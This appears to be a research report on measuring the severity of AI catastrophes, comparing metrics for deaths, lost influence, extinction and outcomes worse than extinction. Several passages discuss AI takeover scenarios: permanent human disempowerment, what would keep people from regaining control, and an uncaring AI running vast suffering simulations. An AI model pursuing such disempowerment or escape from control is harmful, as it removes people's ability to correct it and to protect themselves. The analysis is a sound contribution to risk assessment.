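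Published definitions of losing control of AI differ on whether recovery is possible. Stix and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report defines it as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. "No clear path" is easier to assess than permanence because it concerns what people can do now. It is also a weaker claim, since people may later find a path.

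Anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides, money ran out or foreign armies invaded. AI could make each of these less likely. Software can outlast any ruler, machines may not desert, an automated economy could pay for its own defence, and a worldwide system would have no foreign enemy. But if AI systems competed with one another, people might be able to ally with one against the rest.

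Benthall recommends studying how people have dominated one another in the past, including with technology, and how well this has worked. Researchers could also usefully study the supply of energy and components to AI systems, how easily people could sabotage that supply, and who would pay to run the systems. An AI that relied on human miners and electricians would be easier to displace than one whose robots could replace every part.

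Evidence about people's own abilities also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki list retained expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives to AI systems and the right to contest decisions. A country whose engineers can still run its power grid without AI has a realistic way to regain control. Recovery is much harder once the last people with that knowledge have died and nobody has access to their manuals, though people might still relearn the skills.

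### The share of future value lost

Instead of measuring influence, we can ask how much worse the future becomes:

share lost = 1 − value of the future that people get ÷ value of the best future they could have had

Extinction has a share of 100% if an empty future has no value. Case F could have almost any share, depending on what makes a future valuable.

| What counts | Share lost in case F |
|---|---|
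| Human wellbeing on Earth | None if people are as satisfied as they could be |
| Human wellbeing and self-government, weighted equally | Half, if wellbeing is as high as possible |
| The number of good human lives in the reachable universe | Almost all, if people stay on Earth |
| Good lives of any kind | Little or none, if AI fills the universe with them |

The third row follows from Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ years of human life in the reachable universe. A population of today's size living on Earth for a billion years would reach less than a quadrillionth of that total. On this view case F is almost exactly as bad as extinction, even if everyone on Earth is happy. The last row gives nearly the opposite answer because it counts the lives of AI systems.

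Measured severity also depends on the baseline. Suppose a comfortable but powerless humanity achieves 30% of the best possible value, while a humanity that kept control would probably have achieved only 20% because of wars and mistakes. Case F is then a 70% loss compared with the best possible future, but a 50% improvement on the future people could have expected.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts some worlds with many survivors as existential catastrophes. These include worlds that nobody wants but nobody can change, worlds that a small group forces on everyone else, and worlds that people want but that fall far short of what was possible. The last type is especially relevant to case F, because contentment alone doesn't show that people have avoided a catastrophe.

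Someone who cares only about wellbeing can reply that nothing terrible has happened. Almost nobody alive today noticeably influences the course of civilisation, and most people don't think this ruins their lives. Humanity as a whole has never chosen its direction very deliberately either, since wars, markets and accidents have shaped much of history. If people in case F keep their health, wealth and families, their daily lives may be much like those of rich people now.

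But people acting together have had influence that no individual had, such as when they abolished legal slavery and agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Some philosophers also argue that living under another's unchecked power is bad even if whoever holds it is kind, just as a slave with a generous master is still not free. Those who accept this view would object to case F even if people had voted for it, especially because later generations would have had no vote.

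Even people who don't value power for its own sake have reason to worry about losing the ability to correct mistakes. Many past societies were confident about practices that people now consider terrible, and today's societies are probably making serious mistakes too. If people in case F discovered one, they could not correct it. This would matter less if the AI systems in charge recognised and corrected moral mistakes better than people do, but people would have no remedy if the systems turned out not to.

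## Outcomes ranked as worse than extinction

Extinction gets the top score on nearly every scale that separates it from lesser disasters. But in case G, everyone survives in lasting misery that they would rather not live through. If that is worse than having no people at all, case G belongs above extinction on the severity scale.

Bostrom suggested that a "hellish" column could be added to his grid, but he assigned no outcomes to it. Sotala and Gloor (2017) filled in the column in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

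| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Long torture followed by death |

One argument that some outcomes are worse than extinction uses an analogy with a single life. In one survey, most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. If one person can suffer a fate worse than death, the argument goes, a civilisation can suffer one worse than extinction. The analogy is incomplete because a civilisation has no experiences of its own, so someone has to decide how to combine the lives of its members into one judgement.

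### Risks of astronomical suffering

Sotala and Gloor define a **risk of astronomical suffering**, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann uses nearly the same definition in the 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*. According to a review by Rozas (2023), Baumann argues that preventing s-risks is a sound priority because their probability is not negligible and people can affect it now.

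David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use a relative threshold in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The suffering an event adds must be large compared with the future suffering that we should expect and could influence, so the threshold rises with the amount of suffering we already expect.

Case G takes time to meet the first definition. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever lived. If they lived 20 years on average, their lives total about 2.3 trillion years. Case G produces 8.2 billion years of misery annually, so it would exceed all past human misery in under 300 years, even if every past human life had been miserable throughout. It would take far longer to exceed the suffering of animals as well.

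Suffering could occur on a much larger scale if minds spread through space. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so even a small share of miserable lives could outweigh all past suffering. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering from natural processes. For example, an AI system indifferent to suffering might run vast simulations that contain suffering minds, or one side in a conflict might threaten to create such minds to extort the other.

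People who prioritize these risks also argue that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than achieving the best ones. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, a few utopian and some terrible, and they would rather remove the terrible tickets than buy more.

### Health states worse than death

Health economists already rate some health states as worse than death, giving them negative values on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. They usually find a state's value by **time trade-off**, asking people how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in that state. If someone is indifferent between six years in full health and ten years with chronic back pain, the back pain has a value of 0.6.

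This question can't produce a negative answer, because nobody can live a negative number of years. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a version that adds ten healthy years to both options when someone would rather die at once than live in the state. The person then chooses between

- Life A: *x* years in full health, then death
- Life B: ten years in full health, then ten years in the bad state, then death

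The interviewer varies *x* until the two lives seem equally good. Suppose this happens at four years. Life B contains ten good years, yet the person values it at only four, so the ten bad years must be worth −6 in total:

value = (*x* − 10) ÷ 10 = (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6

Janssen and colleagues interviewed 121 people in Rotterdam about ten health states. The worst state combined extreme pain, extreme anxiety or depression, and being unable to walk or carry on usual activities. Its average value was −0.104, but respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustering at 0 and −1.

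The method cannot produce a value below −1. Someone who would give up all ten extra healthy years to avoid the state gives it −1, and so does someone who would have given up 50. An older method had no such limit in principle. Researchers asked people how many healthy years, followed by enough years in the bad state to make ten in total, would be as good as immediate death. If *T* is the number of healthy years, the value is −*T* ÷ (10 − *T*). Five healthy years give −1, nine give −9, and nine and three-quarters give −39. Researchers then used various arbitrary rules to rescale such values so that none fell below −1.

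*The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* reports that the older method also left a gap in values around zero, perhaps because people thought differently about the separate questions for states better and worse than death. Adding healthy years to the question creates another problem, because people in earlier studies traded away more time when interviewers offered more, as Janssen and colleagues note.

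The way individual ratings are averaged can determine whether a state is ranked as better or worse than death. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, imagines two friends rating the worst possible state on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Rachel considers the state twice as great a loss from full health as death, which gives it a value of −1. Ross considers death twice as great a loss as the state, which gives it 0.5. Their views are equal and opposite, but the average is −0.25, so the state counts as worse than death. The usual method gives Rachel more influence because her values cover a wider range. If each person's largest possible loss counts equally, the average is zero. A similar correction to Polish data raised the value of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25.

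Several studies also found that average negative values hardly changed as states became more severe, which suggested that people were answering almost at random. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, offer a better explanation. As states get worse, more people start to rate them below death, and their first negative values are just under zero, which keeps the average from falling. Among 983 Dutch respondents, individuals' own ratings did fall with severity, and fell faster for states they rated worse than death than for states they rated better.

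Even so, the position of zero depends heavily on the method and the questionnaire. The value set that Britain adopted from surveys in the 1990s put more than a third of health states below death, with the worst at −0.594. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which used a newer questionnaire in England, put only 5.1% below death, with the worst at −0.285. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* describes a later survey of 1,200 adults that put the worst state at −0.567. The worst possible state of health is unlikely to have changed that much. These differences affect real decisions because NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service, will use values from the newer questionnaire, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

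### A zero point, a sign and a rule for adding lives

A scale that includes case G needs a zero point for individual lives, below which a life is worse for the person living it than no life. It also needs positive and negative values, to show whether an outcome is better or worse than an empty world, and a rule for adding good lives to bad ones.

Sotala and Gloor use the simplest rule, which counts a mostly happy life as +1, no life as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. If everyone alive today had a mostly happy life, each year would be worth 8.2 billion. Extinction would be worth 0 and case G −8.2 billion. Extinction is therefore 8.2 billion a year worse than the happy future, and case G is 16.4 billion a year worse, which makes it twice as bad as extinction.

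The factor of two comes from assuming that misery is exactly as bad as a good life is good. If a good life counted as 1 and people in case G lived at −0.567, the figure from the latest British survey, case G would be 1.57 times as bad as extinction.

Negative values, like zero, have no ordinary logarithm. One way around this is to take the logarithm of an outcome's size and then restore its sign:

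score = sign of *v* × log₁₀(1 + |*v*|)

Here *v* is the value of the outcome and |*v*| is its absolute value. Adding 1 gives an empty world a score of zero. The table applies the formula to a single year just after each event and counts every survivor outside case G as having a good life.

| Case | Value of the year | Score, counting people | Score, counting billions of people |
|---|---|---|---|
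| A. Cyberattack | 8.2 billion | 9.914 | 0.964 |
| B. Epidemic | 8.18 billion | 9.913 | 0.963 |
| C. War | 7.38 billion | 9.868 | 0.923 |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 82 million | 7.914 | 0.034 |
| E. Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | 8.2 billion | 9.914 | 0.964 |
| G. Lasting misery | −8.2 billion | −9.914 | −0.964 |

Higher scores are better, so G is now clearly the worst outcome. Both columns rank the outcomes in the same order but space them differently. Counting individual people puts D almost as far above extinction as G is below it, while counting in billions puts D only slightly above extinction. The unit of counting is arbitrary, so these scores can rank outcomes but can't show how much worse one is than another. Case F counts as no loss, as it did in wellbeing-years.

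Some scales have no grade for outcomes worse than extinction. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates scenarios from 1 to 10, where 10 means that an existential catastrophe is certain. Its summary table lists the severity as "??" for a group of futures that includes the suffering of conscious AI systems, partly because the rating depends on whether suffering matters more than happiness.

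### Which is worse, extinction or lasting misery?

| View | Worse outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | G, unless enough good lives follow | Extinction adds nothing, while misery subtracts |
| Making people happy, not making happy people | G | Never existing harms nobody, but a miserable life harms the person who lives it |
| Suffering-focused | G, by a wide margin | Preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness |
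| No common scale | Neither | Survival and misery are different kinds of thing |

**Total views** add up all the wellbeing there will ever be. They rank case G below extinction if the misery never ends, but not necessarily if it does. For example, a thousand years of misery followed by a million years of good lives at the same population has a large positive total, so it ranks above extinction. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish a "net suffering outcome", in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, from a "pan-generational" one, in which they do so across all the people who will ever live. A classical utilitarian might accept the first for the sake of a better future, but would never accept the second.

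On **person-affecting views**, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On the narrowest version, only people alive at the start count. If they have 40 years left on average, extinction deprives them of 328 billion years of life in total. In case G they live those years in misery instead, which is worse for them, but only by a limited amount.

Other versions also count the misery of people born later, without treating the absence of happy people as a loss. The harm in case G then grows for as long as the situation lasts and reaches 8.2 trillion years of misery after a millennium, 25 times the years of life lost to extinction. Parfit's argument that extinction is uniquely bad because of the lives it prevents is weak under these versions. But Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that philosophers have struggled to state precisely how creating a happy person could be neutral.

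People with **suffering-focused views** rank case G far below extinction for different reasons. Some think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others follow a Buddhist or Epicurean idea that happiness is the absence of suffering, so an empty world lacks nothing.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) doubts that positive value exists and sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless. He still considers involuntary extinction terrible because it consists of billions of deaths. In his view, it differs from a disaster with ten million deaths only in the number killed.

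People who reject a common scale may say that case G is better for human survival and worse for human wellbeing, and that nothing settles which matters more. Some philosophers make the deeper objection that a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing, not even zero, so there is nothing to compare a miserable life with. Time trade-off doesn't resolve this objection, because it compares a shorter life with a longer one, not a life with never having lived.

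But even they can say that it would be wrong to create a person who will only suffer. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to avoid case G, and that reason grows stronger with each generation, whether or not extinction has a value of zero. Most views that compare extinction with a case as extreme as G therefore rank G as worse. They differ much more on how much worse it is, and on less extreme cases.

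### A future where most lives are good

Suppose that 99% of 8.2 billion people have good lives and the other 1%, or 82 million people, live in constant agony. Let *k* be the number of good lives needed to make up for one terrible life. Althaus and Gloor call this the normative exchange rate, "normative" because it expresses a moral judgement. The total value is

8.118 billion − *k* × 82 million

| Good lives needed per terrible life (*k*) | Total value | Compared with extinction |
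|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.036 billion | Better |
| 10 | 7.298 billion | Better |
| 99 | 0 | Equal |
| 1,000 | −73.9 billion | Worse |
| No number is enough | No finite value | Worse |

Under Sotala and Gloor's rule of +1 and −1, which corresponds to the first row, this future isn't a net suffering outcome because happy people greatly outnumber unhappy ones. Someone who would refuse a year of constant agony in exchange for 99 extra years of happiness might put *k* above 99 and prefer an empty world. Others would refuse that trade for themselves but still think it monstrous to wish that eight billion good lives didn't exist.

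Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, which they count as an s-risk but not an existential risk. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, which would be less than one person in today's population. Yet the unhappy beings outnumber everyone alive today by more than a quadrillion to one. The total is positive if *k*, the number of happy beings needed to offset one unhappy being, is below ten billion.

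A single net figure doesn't show the victims in either example. A future with 8.036 billion good lives and no suffering has the same total as the first row of the table. It is better to report the numbers of good and terrible lives separately and let readers apply their own exchange rate.

### Can outsiders judge whether a life is worth living?

Healthy people often rate disabilities and illnesses as worse than the people who live with them do. Most respondents in time trade-off studies have never experienced the states they rate, and even the patients in the survey that Sotala and Gloor cite were partly imagining conditions they might face. An analyst could therefore label a hard but worthwhile life as worse than death. There is good reason to fear this mistake, since governments have justified killing disabled people by claiming their lives weren't worth living.

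Sotala and Gloor reply that some people living with terrible conditions choose voluntary euthanasia where the law allows it. This is better evidence than a survey, but it shows only that those people judged their own lives not worth continuing, and it doesn't support a judgement about anyone else in the same condition. The choice to go on living is also ambiguous, because people may stay alive out of fear of dying or duty to their families.

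Case G avoids the problem because it is defined as a case whose people would rather not live through it. That preference can't be assumed for a real society, so any decision to rank one below extinction should rely on what its members say when they are free to answer honestly, and should leave a wide margin around zero. The large differences between the British value sets suggest how wide that margin needs to be.

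### Could the ranking excuse extinction?

If some futures are worse than extinction, someone might conclude that causing extinction is a way to prevent them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) raises a related worry about people at AI companies who want to maximise total wellbeing. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people, pursuing this aim might mean replacing humanity with them. The article cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The estimate is not a survey result, but even a small number of such people could matter if they had enough influence.

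A preference for an empty world over case G doesn't by itself make extinction a sensible precaution. Suppose humanity's survival leads either to a good future or, with probability *p*, to case G. If terrible lives count *k* times as much as good ones, survival has a higher expected value than extinction when

*p* < 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

For extinction to look better, the chance of case G must exceed 50% if *k* = 1 but only 1% if *k* = 99, so this reply fails for people who give suffering very great weight.

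People whose ranking of outcomes gives them no reason to avoid extinction need another reason not to cause it, such as a rule against killing people without their consent. Such a rule applies whatever ranking a person accepts. Knutsson's objections to imposing serious risks on unconsenting people support a similar rule, although he also uses them to criticise efforts to preserve humanity that put future people at risk of extreme suffering.

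Althaus and Gloor also urge people who focus on suffering to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction, because both sides do better by compromising than by obstructing each other. Sotala and Gloor similarly recommend measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Knutsson thinks both sides could support preventing major wars, for example.

### Tiny probabilities and uncertain sentience

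An outcome with 10²⁵ suffering beings can dominate a ranking by expected suffering even if its probability is minuscule. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected number of victims is ten trillion, more than 1,000 times the number in case G. If the chance is one in 10¹⁸, the expected number is ten million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities, so the ranking would depend on a guess.

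Althaus and Gloor reply that the probability isn't tiny, because such suffering could arise in many ways. If there were 20 independent routes, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 9.5%. They also point out that evolution, which is indifferent to suffering, has produced a great deal of it in wild animals, and that technology has so far made life worse for farmed ones. These precedents make large-scale suffering plausible, but we can't infer from them how likely it is on the scale of 10²⁵ beings. The 20 routes may also share a cause, such as the spread of uncaring AI systems through space, in which case they aren't independent and the 9.5% figure doesn't hold.

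A severity scale avoids this problem if it leaves probability out, though whoever sets priorities still has to defend an estimate.

Uncertainty about who can suffer is harder to leave out. Many of the possible victims are AI systems or parts of them, which Althaus and Gloor call "subroutines". *Suicidal Compassion* notes some evidence that AI models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but no conclusive proof that they feel anything. If the 10²⁵ beings have a 1% chance of being sentient, the expected number of victims is 10²³, which still far outweighs any harm to people on Earth. But the beings may well be either all sentient or all not, in which case the true number of victims would be either 10²⁵ or zero.

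Excluding such beings isn't neutral either, because a scale that counted only humans would record no harm if people prospered while AI systems suffered in vast numbers. An analyst can instead rate severity twice, once assuming the systems are sentient and once assuming they are not. The difference between the ratings would show how much the assessment depends on AI sentience, which nobody can yet determine.

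## How the choice of metric makes severity look continuous or all-or-nothing

Some metrics place catastrophes along a continuous range, while others sort them into a few groups. We can find out how much of the difference comes from the metric by keeping the outcomes and their probabilities fixed and changing only the scale.

### One distribution on four scales

Suppose an AI catastrophe is going to kill at least 100 people, with a 5% chance of extinction. The other 95% is spread evenly over the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of deaths to survivors), from 100 deaths up to 100 survivors. This range covers 15.8 tenfold increases in the ratio, and each has a probability of 6%. A disaster that kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people is therefore as likely as one that leaves between 1,000 and 10,000 alive. These probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are much more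 pessimistic than real forecasts.

Counting future lives requires an assumption about recovery. One possible assumption is that groups of fewer than 5,000 survivors die out, with the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, and that larger groups recover fully, so the only lives lost are those of the people killed.

The table divides each scale into ten equal parts and shows how much probability falls at the bottom, in the middle and at the top.

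| Scale | Lowest tenth | Middle eight tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42% | 11% | 47% | Two peaks |
| Logarithm of deaths | 5% | 38% | 57% | Level, then a spike at the top |
| Log-odds | 9.5% | 76% | 9.5% | Level, with extinction (5%) off the scale |
| Future lives lost | 85% | 0% | 15% | Two spikes with nothing between them |

The two graphs show the same beliefs, but AI catastrophes appear to form a continuum on the log-odds graph and to be either fairly small or nearly total on the graph of deaths.

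### Why the shape changes

The height of such a graph is a density, meaning the probability per unit of the scale. When we change the scale, the density follows a simple rule:

density on the new scale = density on the old scale × old units per new unit

Changing scales makes probability denser where the new scale squeezes many outcomes into a small space, and less dense where it stretches them. For example, the range from 50% to 51% of humanity killed covers 0.017 steps of log-odds, so it has a 0.1% chance. The range from 98% to 99% covers 0.31 steps and has a 1.8% chance. Both ranges are one percentage point wide on the scale of deaths, so the graph is about 18 times higher between 98% and 99% than between 50% and 51%.

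On the logarithmic scale of deaths, the density is 6% divided by the share of humanity that survives. It stays near 6% per step for small disasters, but is twice as high when half of humanity dies and 100 times as high when 99% die. *The Benford phenomenon for random variables. Discussion of Feller's way* (2012) gives the general formula for base-10 logarithms. The paper calls it a "disaster" that a quantity can be widely spread on one scale but not on the other.

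The two peaks can appear even when the probability isn't spread evenly. Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unit-log-symmetric models* that a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on 50%, has two peaks on the scale of shares whenever its standard deviation is more than √2, or about 1.41. This figure is in natural-log units and equals 0.61 of the base-10 steps used here. Near the middle, at a natural log-odds of *z*, the bell curve lowers the logarithm of the density by *z*²/(2*σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation, while the change of scale raises it by about *z*²/4. The two effects cancel when *σ*² = 2, and if the curve is any wider, the middle becomes a dip. With a standard deviation of 2, the peaks are at about 2% and 98% killed.

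A peak can also contain very little probability. Suppose we leave out the 5% for extinction, and each step up the log-odds scale is half as likely as the one before. The chance that more than half of humanity dies is then 0.4%, but the graph of deaths still has a second peak at the top, where the last percentage point is about 20 times as likely as a percentage point near the middle.

### A false gap between galaxies

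Astronomers have met the same problem. In optical surveys, most galaxies are either red or blue, with few in the "green valley" between, and many astronomers took this as evidence of two separate populations. In *The Galaxy End Sequence*, Eales, de Vis and colleagues (2016) simulated galaxies spread evenly over the logarithm of the ratio of star-formation rate to mass. The simulated galaxies still showed a clear red peak, because colour barely changes below a certain ratio and about half of the simulated range was below it.

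*The Causes of the Red Sequence, the Blue Cloud, the Green Valley* (2018) extends the explanation to the blue group and finds a second cause, which is that optical surveys pick up too few of the galaxies in the valley. A survey at submillimetre wavelengths found a "green mountain" there instead. Lists of AI scenarios may have similar gaps. Stix and colleagues, for instance, dropped every scenario whose cost they couldn't estimate, so an empty stretch in their list may be due only to those omissions.

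The simulation shows that a scale can create a peak, but not that every peak is false. Eales and colleagues allow that the minority of galaxies that rotate slowly may have formed differently. To find out whether catastrophes fall into separate groups, researchers likewise need evidence about how disasters unfold, such as whether small groups of survivors can recover.

### What no rescaling can change

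An order-preserving rescaling, which never places a milder outcome above a worse one, doesn't change the probability of an outcome at least as bad as any given one. The median outcome therefore stays the same, a property that *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) calls quantile invariance. In the example, the median disaster kills 72% of humanity, or 5.9 billion people, whichever scale we use.

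The average severity depends on the metric. The mean number of deaths is 4.3 billion, but the mean logarithm of deaths is 8.02, which corresponds to 104 million deaths.

The 5% chance of extinction stays at 5% on every scale because all of it belongs to a single outcome, so this discontinuity is real. By comparison, the chance of exactly 100 survivors is about 0.03%.

Gaps are less reliable. A range of outcomes with no probability stays empty on any scale, but its width varies. A scale that jumps can also create a gap where no outcome is missing. The count of future lives jumps from 8.2 billion to 10¹⁶ when the number of survivors falls from 5,000 to 4,999. Suppose instead that the chance of extinction rises evenly with each tenfold fall in survivors, from zero at one million survivors to certainty at 100. If we score outcomes by expected loss, 24% of the probability then lies between the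 two spikes, so the gap in the table comes from an assumption about recovery.

Rescaling does no harm if the analyst converts the results back. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. The largest wars were so extreme that the average death toll appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale so that the death of everyone corresponded to infinity, fitted a standard curve and converted the answer back into deaths. The resulting average was at least 1.5 times the recorded average. Their scale barely changes the figures for wars of the sizes that have occurred, but it turns the death of 99% of 7.2 billion people into a score of about 33 billion, which would badly mislead a reader who took it for a death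 toll.

### Three ways a continuum disappears

**Compression at the top** occurs when severity is measured by the logarithm of deaths. In the example, 58% of the probability is above one billion deaths, but that range takes up less than one step of the scale. Converting the logarithms back into deaths undoes the compression.

The five-level rubric in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has **wide bins**. Judged by deaths alone, the whole distribution falls into two levels, with 24% at level 4 and 76% at level 5. No conversion can recover the differences within a level. Starting level 5 at 10 million deaths instead of one million would move 6% of the probability from level 5 to level 4. The Delphi study also warns that small changes to its anchors could move some risks across the 10% line it uses to compare them.

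The scale of future lives has two spikes because whether humanity recovers outweighs everything else. A disaster that kills 100 people and one that kills eight billion look the same on this scale if the survivors rebuild. This follows from a view about what matters, so it can't be corrected as a technical fault.

### When two peaks are a claim about value

Someone who holds that view can reply that value isn't an arbitrary scale, and that if future lives are what matters, the two spikes show that the stakes really are all-or-nothing. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into "very good ones and very bad ones", and less useful when they vary continuously. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls the view that futures fall into two such groups Dichotomy, and examines three arguments for it.

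One argument is that the outcomes themselves may be nearly all-or-nothing, because any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

The other arguments are about how to measure value. Value may have an upper limit, so that extra wellbeing counts for less and less. On one such scale (the hyperbolic tangent), futures with 1, 2 and 3 units of wellbeing have values of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, and all futures with more wellbeing have values even closer to 1. But badness doesn't seem to have a lower limit, so the values of terrible futures would still vary widely. Alternatively, the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, which would put the value of every other future close to zero. Forethought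 replies that different groups may divide the resources. A future that put a tenth of them to the best use would have about a tenth of the maximum value, and any other fraction is possible too.

One reply to *Against Maxipok*, the Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, argues that division could have the opposite effect, because the good and bad choices of a vast number of independent groups would average out and most futures would have similar total value. Another reply defends the weaker claim that most things humanity could permanently lock in would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. Nobody has the evidence to settle these questions, so a two-peaked graph of future value mostly reflects its author's assumptions.

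The assumptions can affect decisions. Forethought imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every future year 5% less valuable. The change in expected value is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.04

The first term is the gain from a higher chance of survival, and the second is the loss from a worse future. A metric that records only whether an existential catastrophe happens counts the gain but not the loss, so it ranks the worse option higher.

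A crude metric may still be useful because, as another forum reply points out, rival powers could agree much more easily on not ending the world than on which values to lock in. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* suggests separating how long humanity lasts from how good its future is. Duration may be nearly all-or-nothing, since people may either die out within a thousand years or survive for billions, but quality could take any value between the best and the worst possible.

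### Where the metrics disagree about order

The table brings together the scores of the seven test cases. It leaves out Turchin and Denkenberger's colours, which need a probability.

| Metric | A. Cyberattack | B. Epidemic | C. War | D. 99% killed | E. Extinction | F. Lost influence | G. Misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 300 | 20 million | 820 million | 8.118 billion | 8.2 billion | 0 | 0 |
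| Richardson's magnitude | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | None | None |
| Caldera and Wirasinghe's level | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share killed | 0.000004% | 0.24% | 10% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At least 10% killed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log-odds | −7.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | 2.0 | Above all others | Below all others | Below all others |
| Output per person falls 10%, from deaths alone | No | No | No | No | Undefined | No | Unclear |
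| Dollars, at $14.2 million per death | $204 billion | $284 trillion | $11,600 trillion | $115,300 trillion | $116,400 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Equivalent cut in consumption | Near 0% | 1.7% | 41% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insured loss, if covered | At the limit | At the limit | At the limit | At the limit | Nobody to claim | None | Unclear |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
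| AIRO threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Delphi study rubric | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Probably 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Bostrom's 2002 grid | Local, endurable | Global, endurable | Global, endurable | Global, endurable | Existential | Existential | Existential |
| Bostrom's 2013 grid | Local, endurable | Global, endurable | Global, endurable | Crushing | Existential | Unclear | Existential |
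| Torres's three axes | Local, passing | Global, passing | Global, passing | Global, passing | Global, terminal | Global, lasting | Global, lasting |
| Stix and colleagues' cost score | 76.7 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 99.1 | 100 | None | Unclear |
| Logarithm of person-years lost | 3.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 18.9 | None | None |
| Influence lost for good | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Wellbeing in the next year | 8.2 billion | 8.18 billion | 7.38 billion | 82 million | 0 | 8.2 billion | −8.2 billion |

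When a metric gives a clear answer for two neighbouring cases from A to E, it never ranks the earlier one above the later one, though many metrics give ties. The metrics differ mainly in how far apart they place the five cases.

For cases F and G, the metrics disagree about rank. A death count puts both below the cyberattack, the rubric puts F in its top level, and the wellbeing score makes G the worst case and F as good as A. Stretching the scale of deaths can move F nearer to the cyberattack but never past it, so no rescaling can reconcile these metrics, which measure different losses.

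### An index, a profile or a partial ranking

A **weighted index** converts every loss into one unit, such as deaths, and adds them up. The table shows two analysts' conversions, assuming that the people in case G keep their influence and that extinction also counts as a loss of influence.

| | Influence lost for good | Future generations lost | Lasting misery | Order, mildest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
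| First analyst | 1 billion deaths | 100 billion deaths | 10 billion deaths | A, B, C, F, D, G, E |
| Second analyst | 10 million deaths | 100 billion deaths | 200 billion deaths | A, F, B, C, D, E, G |

An index always gives a complete ranking, but the weights determine where F and G rank. Anyone who sees only the total can't tell whether the analysts disagree about the facts or about values.

A **profile** reports each loss separately.

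| Case | Killed | Future generations lost | Influence lost for good | Lasting misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | 300 | No | No | No |
| B. Epidemic | 20 million | No | No | No |
| C. War | 820 million | No | No | No |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 8.118 billion | No | No | No |
| E. Extinction | 8.2 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | None | No | Yes | No |
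| G. Lasting misery | None | No | Depends on the cause | Yes |

Sienicki and Sienicki favour this approach for existential outcomes. Giudici and colleagues also argue that a single severity score would lose information about direct, indirect and inferred harm, although they then reduce the three ratings to one index of concentration.

A **partial ranking** uses the profile but places one outcome above another only if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. This ranks 11 of the 21 pairs, putting A to E in order and extinction above F. Nine pairs stay unranked, and the ranking of F and G depends on whether the people in G have also lost their influence. Adding money as a measure wouldn't change this, since the epidemic and everything worse would surely cost more than $200 billion.

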